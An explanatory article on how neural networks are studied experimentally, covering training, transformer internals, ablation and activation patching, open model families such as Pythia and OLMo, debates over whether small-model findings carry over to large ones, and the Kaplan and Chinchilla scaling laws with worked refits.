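# How neural networks are studied empirically, and how far small-scale findings carry over to larger models

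## What researchers measure, and what it means for a finding to carry over

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, or parameters. Language models are neural networks that take in text and give a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers choose an architecture, collect data and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters, rather than writing the model's rules themselves. Nobody can simply read off from the trained model why it behaves as it does, so researchers study neural networks by experiment. They train many networks under controlled conditions, take measurements during training, and alter the insides of trained networks to see what changes. Most of these experiments involve models far smaller than the ones people use, mainly because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Almost every result therefore raises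 the question of whether it holds for larger models.

### Training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, at each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text, and lower is better.

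Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the set of all parameters, t is the step number, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from one batch of text, and common optimisers rescale that estimate before applying it. The learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training starts. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND operations of compute, about two per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient.

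The starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data are random. A random seed fixes both, so comparing two runs that differ only in their seeds shows how much a result varies by chance. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through a run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that, unusually for a science, the experimenter knows the equation that governs how the weights change and can record every weight, gradient and activation (an internal value that the network computes while processing an input). They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to the complex interactions between data, architecture and learning rule, all of which the experimenter can inspect.

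### Inside a transformer

Later sections deal mostly with the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most work on model internals now uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

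Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 30 without the layers between changing its output. This is why Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends this idea by treating two components as connected when the directions one writes to align with those the other reads from far more than expected by chance.

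Layers contain two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions. If x_j is the stream at position j, a head adds to position i the vector

W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

The numbers A_ij set how much position i takes from each position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O set what the head copies and in what form it arrives. A separate pair of matrices produces A_ij from the contents of the positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the rest of the processing. Each multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. The values in the middle are the block's neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones, while an MLP block has access only to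 the current one. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", only attention heads can therefore bring information about the Colosseum to the last word, where the model has to predict "Rome". A circuit is a set of heads, MLP blocks or neurons that together produce a behaviour, along with the connections between them.

### Three kinds of experiment

One experimental design changes a single factor in training and compares the outcome. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They used the same remaining text but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to stereotyped pronouns, stereotyped answers fell at every size, and the largest model came to favor anti-stereotyped answers. Since nothing else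 differed, the pronouns caused the change, which a comparison of models trained on two different datasets could not have shown. However, the experiment changed only the last 7% of training, and a second bias test gave much noisier results.

Researchers can record quantities during training without a second run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) followed 50 runs at five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At every size, accuracy on the easier benchmarks began to climb around step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it dropped again at all sizes except the largest. Records like these can establish when something happens, in what order, and whether the timing depends on model size, but they are weaker evidence about causes. All 50 runs used batches of about 2 million tokens, so each model had processed about 2 billion tokens by step 1,000. Researchers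 therefore cannot determine from the curves alone whether the number of steps or the number of tokens matters.

The remaining design intervenes on a finished model. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, then measures how the model's performance changes. Removing almost anything does some damage, so an ablation needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared removing a task's circuit with removing a random set of components of the same number and type, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most of the six tasks, removing the circuit did more damage. But removing circuits that belonged to other tasks lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit, which did only 0.7 percentage points more damage with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points more with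 another. These circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. An ablation can therefore show that a model depends on a component without showing that the component is specific to the task.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's output with the output from another prompt. The example in *PatchLens* (2026) takes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation from the first run pasted in. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark was meant. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim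 and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pasting from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language.

The direction of pasting also matters. Pasting activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting from the corrupted prompt into the working one shows whether they are necessary to maintain it. The two results can differ. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect and makes it look useless. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this redundancy in real models, where "backup" heads take over when a researcher ablates the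 head that normally does the job. They cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up about 70% of the lost effect.

Most patching studies change one component at a time and then add the findings together into a circuit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that this can miss interactions, where one component's effect depends on the state of another. Suppose a model's output is a cubic polynomial in two components, and the second component's output is a linear function of the first. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching one component at a time can determine only seven independent combinations of them. With five components, it can determine only 16 out of 56. Changing components together can reveal the interactions. When Kadu and colleagues did this for two heads of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019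 model from OpenAI, the downstream head's effect shifted by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. The assumption that effects can be measured separately and added held up well in this case, though they treat the result as exploratory.

### Open model families

Published weights are enough for ablation and patching. The other two designs need the training data, its order and the checkpoints, which few developers release. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for such studies. It has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each and a tool that reconstructs every batch. Biderman and colleagues needed these materials for the pronoun experiment. Size is not quite the only difference between the models. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has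 16, and the learning rate falls as the models grow.

Pythia originally had one run per size and dataset, so researchers could not measure how much its results depended on chance. PolyPythias has 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was steady across seeds, but individual answers varied. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size agreed at about 0.5. At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden spikes in loss and finished as outliers. A researcher with a single run of that size would have had trouble telling whether it was an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to train larger models.

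The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, extend the open approach to larger sizes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with all the checkpoints, data and code. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which the team priced at $2.75 million. Training it with ten different seeds would cost ten times as much. The team made many development decisions using small models, but on some tasks small models score no better than chance, and noise hides the differences between them. The team therefore pooled related tasks and devised substitute measures for small models.

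Other researchers can now use released checkpoints to study how models change during training, without training the models themselves. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which skills appear across checkpoints from OLMo, Pythia and the LLM360 project, leaving out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with brain recordings and repeats the test on two Pythia models. More checkpoints are still being released, including those from every major stage of training for the 16-billion-parameter model described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

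All of these are small by current standards. The smallest networks in the range are toy networks of one or two layers, often with fewer than a million parameters. Those that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. The largest model whose size is public is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (July 2026) reported that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and called it the largest open-weight model to that date. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), each token uses 16 of 896 experts and 104 billion parameters. By total parameters, Kimi K3 is about 230 times the size of the largest Pythia model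 and nearly 7,000 times the size of the largest PolyPythias model.

### Four things that may carry over

Across gaps like these, "the finding carries over" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An exact number may carry over from small models to larger ones. In PolyPythias, accuracy rose near step 1,000 across model sizes spanning a roughly thirtyfold range. The learning rates in Pythia did not carry over. Biderman and colleagues used 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00012 for the 12-billion-parameter one, so copying the small model's setting to the large one would have given it about eight times the rate they used.

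A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute increase. Its form may carry over to a new dataset or architecture even if its constants change. Simon and colleagues compare such formulas to Hooke's law in physics. Every spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, within limits, but someone still has to measure each spring's stiffness, and the limits can't be derived from the law.

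Researchers also measure whether a phenomenon occurs at all, whatever its size or timing. A phenomenon seen in small models may be absent from larger ones, and the reverse also happens. The late drop in accuracy in PolyPythias appeared in the smaller models but not at 410 million parameters. In Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found a link between how often a term appeared in the training text and how well the model answered questions involving it, but only after 65,000 steps and only in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more. Smaller models showed almost no sign of it. In delayed generalisation, a network succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Researchers first found this in small networks on artificial tasks, so it too may not carry over to larger models.

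A mechanism may also carry over, meaning that components of the larger model play the same role. Head 5 in one model does not correspond to head 5 in another, so researchers have to match components by what they read, what they write and what fails without them. The main example is induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text and which Elhage and colleagues first described in two-layer models. Similar behaviour at both sizes does not show that the mechanism is the same, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. A mismatch between two circuits does not show that the mechanisms differ, because the circuits also depend on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani applied two circuit-finding methods to the same models and tasks, and only about 23% of the heads and MLP blocks found by either method appeared in both circuits. Anyone comparing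 circuits across sizes therefore needs to use one method throughout and know how much its circuits vary between models of the same size.

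## Arguments for and against reasoning from small models to large ones

In a series of essays published in 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that machine learning systems change qualitatively as they scale, so extrapolating current trends is a poor way to predict what future systems will be like. Yet he also argued that findings from well-chosen experiments often still hold after those changes.

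### Broken trends and lasting findings

Steinhardt took the name for the first claim from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and gave four examples from the history of AI. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990 (in 2021 dollars). Cheaper storage helped IBM publish a statistical translation model in 1988, when the idea was almost forty years old. Faster hardware later made deep networks practical, and they replaced largely hand-built translation systems. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning), though nobody had trained them to do so. In the last example, delayed generalisation (grokking), networks that had perfect accuracy on their training examples after 1,000 steps began to succeed on unseen ones only after about 100,000.

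Steinhardt dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Trends were breaking more and more often, which counts against using them to forecast. Four examples are not many, and he acknowledged that his list probably favoured recent events, so he looked at how common such changes are in other sciences and found them throughout biology. For instance, a small molecule has too few possible states to carry a genome, and DNA can do so only because it is long.

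For the second claim, Steinhardt pointed first to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Large-scale pretraining and few-shot learning were both developed later, but he knew of no neural network that was immune, and the main partial remedy had stayed the same. His second example was the finding, from about 2016, that a network already trained on a large dataset needs fewer labelled examples to learn a new task, and that more and better data reduces the number further. Third, he forecast that networks in situations unlike their training would score about 8 on a scale from 0 (behaving randomly) to 10 (behaving exactly as intended), provided that the training data were varied and the network was already accurate on familiar cases.

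Few-shot learning appears on both sides of this argument. It surprised anyone tracking whether a model could do a task from examples in its prompt, but it continued a decline, visible for years, in the number of labelled examples a model needed. Whether a finding carries over can therefore depend on which quantity researchers track, and Steinhardt accepted that choosing that quantity takes thought as well as data.

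He chose findings that had held up and did not count the ones that had failed, which weakens his evidence. The findings he chose are also broad regularities, and none of them predicts a number for a larger model or shows that the larger model works the same way inside.

### The phage group and the aliens

Machine learning had not yet grown by many orders of magnitude, so Steinhardt turned to biology, where findings in single-celled bacteria have carried over to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells. His main example was the phage group, which studied bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria. *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* dates the start of the group's work to 1938, under Max Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Emory Ellis. Most biologists at the time studied more complex organisms, and some doubted that they could learn much from something as simple as a virus.

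In 1943, Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures of the bacterium *E. coli*, exposed them to a phage and counted the survivors. The counts varied widely, because in some cultures a resistance mutation had happened early, by chance, and left many descendants. If exposure had caused the resistance, the counts should have been similar. In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to show that only the phage's DNA enters the cell, and that this DNA is enough to produce new phages (*A Century of Bacteriophages*). Francis Crick and colleagues later used phages to show that cells read the genetic code three letters at a time (*The Age of Phage*). All three findings hold for humans, but the choice of organism still mattered. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that bacteria have other defences against phages, which biologists discovered much later,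 and that a different strain of *E. coli* might have made the 1943 results harder to interpret.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that the phage group had some idea of what to look for, because it wanted mechanisms that humans share and biologists already knew a great deal about humans. The commenter thought AI researchers are more like aliens with a very different biology who study *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth, whom they have never met. Those aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by dividing in two and perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients.

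The history only partly supports the point about knowing what to look for. According to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, Delbrück came to biology hoping to find paradoxes like those of quantum physics. He never found any, but the search led to his discoveries. The aliens' bigger problem is that they cannot check their conclusions. Biologists could test whether findings from bacteria held in plants, mice and people. Researchers can likewise test a finding from small models on any large model they have access to, but not on models that nobody has built.

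Steinhardt anticipated another objection, that all living things share ancestors and neural networks do not. He replied that the reason a finding carries over is often obvious only in hindsight, and that shared ancestry does not guarantee agreement. Gene regulation, for example, works somewhat differently in bacteria and humans. Both replies are fair, but ancestry still helps explain which findings carried over. They concern machinery that existed before the lineages split and has changed little since. *The unseen world* describes how the microbiologist Albert Kluyver saw the same unity in metabolism when he realised that different types of respiration all transfer electrons from a donor to an acceptor. The aliens' mistakes concern traits that arose later. They would be wrong to expect a person to divide in two, although human cells do.

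Engineers often give small and large networks the same architecture, training rule and data. Although the networks have no common ancestor, two Pythia models are therefore more alike in design than a bacterium and a human. The analogy with biology gives some reason to expect the consequences of a shared design to carry over, but much less reason to expect this of anything a model acquires only once it is large. Researchers cannot use the analogy to determine which findings belong in which group.

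Biological terms are now common in AI research. For example, AI safety researchers have borrowed the term "model organisms" for models they deliberately train to misbehave, as *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which studies artificial languages that break the rules of human ones, compares GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to the white mice used in vaccine tests. It assumes that its results will transfer easily to most language models because GPT-2 small's architecture is representative. But it also expects larger models to give less obvious results, because they could handle such languages through memorization alone. If so, this finding may not transfer to them.

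### Learning mechanics

Steinhardt also suggested checking within five years whether machine learning had found phenomena that survived repeated changes of the kind he described. Economists study complex systems too, and their findings often fail outside the original setting, but he expected machine learning to do better because controlled experiments are so easy to run. In April 2026, about four years later, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of neural networks was emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics called mechanics, because it would describe how training moves a network's parameters. It would mainly predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, rather than the behaviour of individual neurons.

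They offer five bodies of evidence. To begin with, some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions between its layers, which leaves a product of weight matrices:

f(x) = W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 x

One body of work studies deep linear networks, whose output is linear in the input x but not in the weights, so training is still complicated. For certain starting weights and data, the equations show that such a network learns the components of a task one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. A second body of work simplifies the mathematics by letting width or depth go to infinity. In a third, researchers have found simple formulas that describe real networks, including scaling laws and the "edge of stability", a regularity in the curvature of the loss during training. Theorists have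 also separated the effects of some hyperparameters well enough that engineers can tune them on a small model and reuse the values on a large one. Networks with different designs also often end up alike. Different kinds of image generator produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and there is evidence that the internal representations of different models grow more similar as the models improve.

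*thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay by a researcher in the area, compares this last kind of evidence to apples falling at the same rate in New York and Paris, which is probably not a coincidence. But the common cause may lie in the data, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it does. If so, findings should carry over only as far as the data share the relevant structure.

Much of the programme also rests on an unproved assumption, common among theorists, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Similarly, a computer calculating how heat flows through a metal bar divides space and time into small steps, and finer steps bring its answer closer to the continuous solution. In a network, width and depth would play the part of space and time. If the hypothesis is right, a small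 model and a large one can be coarse and fine approximations to the same thing, which would be a very general reason for findings to carry over. They still might not carry over exactly, because a coarse approximation can miss small details.

The hypothesis implies that finite size typically worsens a network's performance but saves data, time, memory and compute. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be false if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. This standard is hard to meet. For example, large learning rates steer training towards flatter regions of the loss, which sometimes helps on unseen data. In some settings, however, theorists can reproduce this effect by adding a curvature penalty to an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, so it does not count as a counterexample. Defenders could answer other apparent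 benefits in the same way.

It is also unclear which infinite network the finite ones approximate. As transformers get deeper, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. The two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions, and theorists do not yet know which matters more. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit its data perfectly and no longer reproduces scaling laws. Two models of different sizes therefore approximate the same limit only if their builders adjust the other settings consistently.

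Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people care about. That fits the hypothesis, since small networks would be the worst approximations. But it also makes the theory harder to test with little compute. Until someone works out where the theory stops applying, a failed prediction in a toy network could mean that the theory is wrong or that the network is too small for it.

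Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent, that large models have revealed new regularities to explain, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. Other critics say that theorists understand only systems far more primitive than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that reaching language models will take considerable time, but point to partial theories that already help with large models, such as rules for scaling hyperparameters. They say that understanding a model's high-level behaviour requires studying it at several levels, just as scientists study people through physics, biology and psychology. They agree with those who want a theory of data, but think the field also needs a theory of the networks themselves. Some people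 ask why humans should work on a theory if AI will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and that human overseers will need an account they can follow.

The reply about partial theories matters most here, because hyperparameter transfer is a working example of using small models to guide work on large ones. However, Simon and colleagues concede that the theory behind this method, which describes infinitely wide networks, does not fully explain why it works at practical widths. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws, either. Engineers use both regularities, although theorists have only partly explained them.

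### Poorly tuned small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models seem unreliable mainly because researchers do not tune them enough. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, fitted a scaling law to the best runs, and checked it on models of up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings at each size could therefore conclude that small models follow different rules. A wider search is practical because one run at a billion parameters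 takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Extrapolation can remain uncertain even after tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the fits gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. This affected their comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they place the layers that keep activations in a stable range. The older design appeared to overtake the newer one at sizes beyond those tested when each had its own irreducible loss, but the newer one stayed ahead when they assumed a shared value. They favoured the newer design, which is also the field's accepted answer, partly because it was easier to tune.

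Their method also works only when the training data stay the same, because changing the data breaks the link between a model's loss and its abilities. Yet developers routinely use small models to choose the data mix for a large one, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes.

### Edge cases

Even when a finding is solid in small networks, explaining it may not be worth much. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this argument about what it calls edge cases, phenomena that challenge researchers' intuitions but are not prominent in practical applications. Its examples are grokking, double descent and lottery tickets, which were introduced in papers that had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025. In double descent, error on unseen data falls as a network gains parameters, then rises, then falls again. The lottery ticket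 hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a smaller one that, trained alone, would match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent, lottery tickets and grokking don't matter much in practice. Double descent is not expected with suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), and it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. The original method for finding a lottery ticket requires training the full network first, which removes the intended saving in compute. Jonathan Frankle, who introduced the lottery ticket hypothesis with Michael Carbin, said in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". Grokking occurs mostly on small artificial datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. The argument about grokking relies on failed attempts to find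 its standard form in realistic training, so it would weaken if someone found it there.

An explanation that fits the case that prompted it may be useless unless it also makes correct predictions elsewhere. To illustrate this, Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd explanation based on rounding a network's parameters to whole numbers and counting the primes. The count tracked performance on unseen data in both double descent and grokking. This happened because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, and in the grokking experiment the weights start close to zero and grow later in training, as performance improves.

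They still think researchers should study these phenomena, but as tests of broad theories. Double descent challenged the bias–variance tradeoff, the textbook principle that making a model more complex helps up to a point and then makes it worse. If that principle always held, there would be no reason to keep enlarging a model once its performance began to fall. Work on lottery tickets supported the idea that a small share of a network's weights matters most, and influenced methods for making models run more efficiently.

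Some researchers will object that curiosity is reason enough to study something, or that many of their colleagues already look for broader lessons. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that most people in the field want their work to be useful eventually, but that published papers often do not reflect this aim. A more serious objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will prove useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that researchers and funders routinely make such estimates. The phage group gives some reason to doubt this reply, because some biologists of the time doubted that phages were worth studying, and the paradoxes that Delbrück hoped for never appeared. But the group used a simple system to ask broad questions about heredity, which is close to what Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend.

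Their advice is harder to reconcile with learning mechanics. They would treat a contrived small network that contradicted a broad theory as a possible counterexample, while Simon and colleagues expect many such failures and would not necessarily give up the theory. The two approaches are compatible only if theorists state beforehand where a theory applies, as Simon and colleagues say they should.

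## Scaling laws fitted to loss across model sizes

Scaling laws are the most widely used way of reasoning from small models to large ones. Developers train a series of small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a larger model before training it. They can also use the formula to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, or to compare two designs without training either at full size. A fit that is good enough for one of these uses can be misleading for another.

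### Making a scaling law

The work starts with a grid of models of several sizes, each trained on several amounts of data. Every loss also depends on the hyperparameters, so careful researchers try many settings at each point of the grid and keep the best run. They then fit a formula to those losses. Most use the one popularised by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company DeepMind:

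L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted formula predicts loss as the sum of three terms: the irreducible loss E, the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the extra loss from training on only D tokens. To test the formula, the researchers train a larger model that they left out of the fit and compare its loss with the prediction.

The standard recipe for finding the five constants, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) restates, compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. Because a search for the best constants can get stuck in a poor solution, the recipe repeats it from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result.

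### Dividing a compute budget

Since C is roughly 6ND, choosing N on a fixed budget also determines D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves only N to choose:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for N and D gives

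N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(1−a), where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent a determines how the best split changes with the budget. If α and β are equal, a is one half, so when the budget grows 100 times, parameters and tokens should each grow 10 times. If a is above one half, parameters should grow faster than tokens.

### A worked example

Hoffmann's team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise values in the source file of the Hoffmann paper (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849). They also refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies the published and refitted constants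 to Chinchilla and to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

| | 1B, original fit | 1B, refit | 70B, original fit | 70B, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.477 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

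The fits agree on the small model, which is within the range of sizes Hoffmann's team trained, but differ by 0.05 on the large one, which is outside that range. The original fit also leaves more room for improvement, putting Chinchilla 0.23 above the irreducible loss, compared with 0.16 in the refit.

The two fits differ even more in the split of compute they imply between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). At the best split, αA/N^α and βB/D^β are equal. For Chinchilla, both are about 0.028 under the refit, so the model is close to optimal. Under the original fit they are 0.029 and 0.041, which means a smaller model trained on more data would have done better. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with their own. Chinchilla's actual ratio was 20, which matches the results of the other two methods that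 Hoffmann's team used.

Besiroglu's team recovered 240 losses for the refit from the colours of the points in a published figure. They found that rounding β to 0.28 in the original fit inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed. Stopping early also explained the suspiciously narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Even the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

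### How two studies reached opposite advice

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of parameters, data or compute when other factors are not limiting it. Doubling the parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5%. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that parameters (N) should grow as C^0.73 and training tokens (D) as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

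Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grew this slowly, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down by then.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent a in three ways. They traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at the same compute, and fitted the formula above. The estimates were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's compute budget, they estimated the best model would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU,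 a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of data, so size and training length were not the only differences. Hoffmann's team ran a smaller, better-controlled test at 10^21 operations. They trained a 2.80-billion-parameter model, close to the size they recommended, and a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size implied by Kaplan's law. Both used the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

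### Errors that shrink with size

Hoffmann's team suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the discrepancy. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so measurements taken early in training came from models whose learning rate had barely begun to fall. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the schedule made little difference. They first reproduced Kaplan's result using models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed the procedure step by step. The table gives the exponent a on two datasets.

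| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team left the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, out of their compute count. This understated compute by roughly 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. They also raised the learning rate from zero over a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for some small models. Their large fixed batch size meant that small models trained for only a few hundred steps. They adjusted for this last problem, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73.

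All three problems were worst in the smallest models. An error that shrinks with model size changes the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolation then magnifies the mistake. An error of the same proportion at every size would have left the exponent unchanged. Porian and colleagues found that the undercounted compute and the poor training settings almost cancelled out in the plot of loss against compute, so the problems were not visible in that plot.

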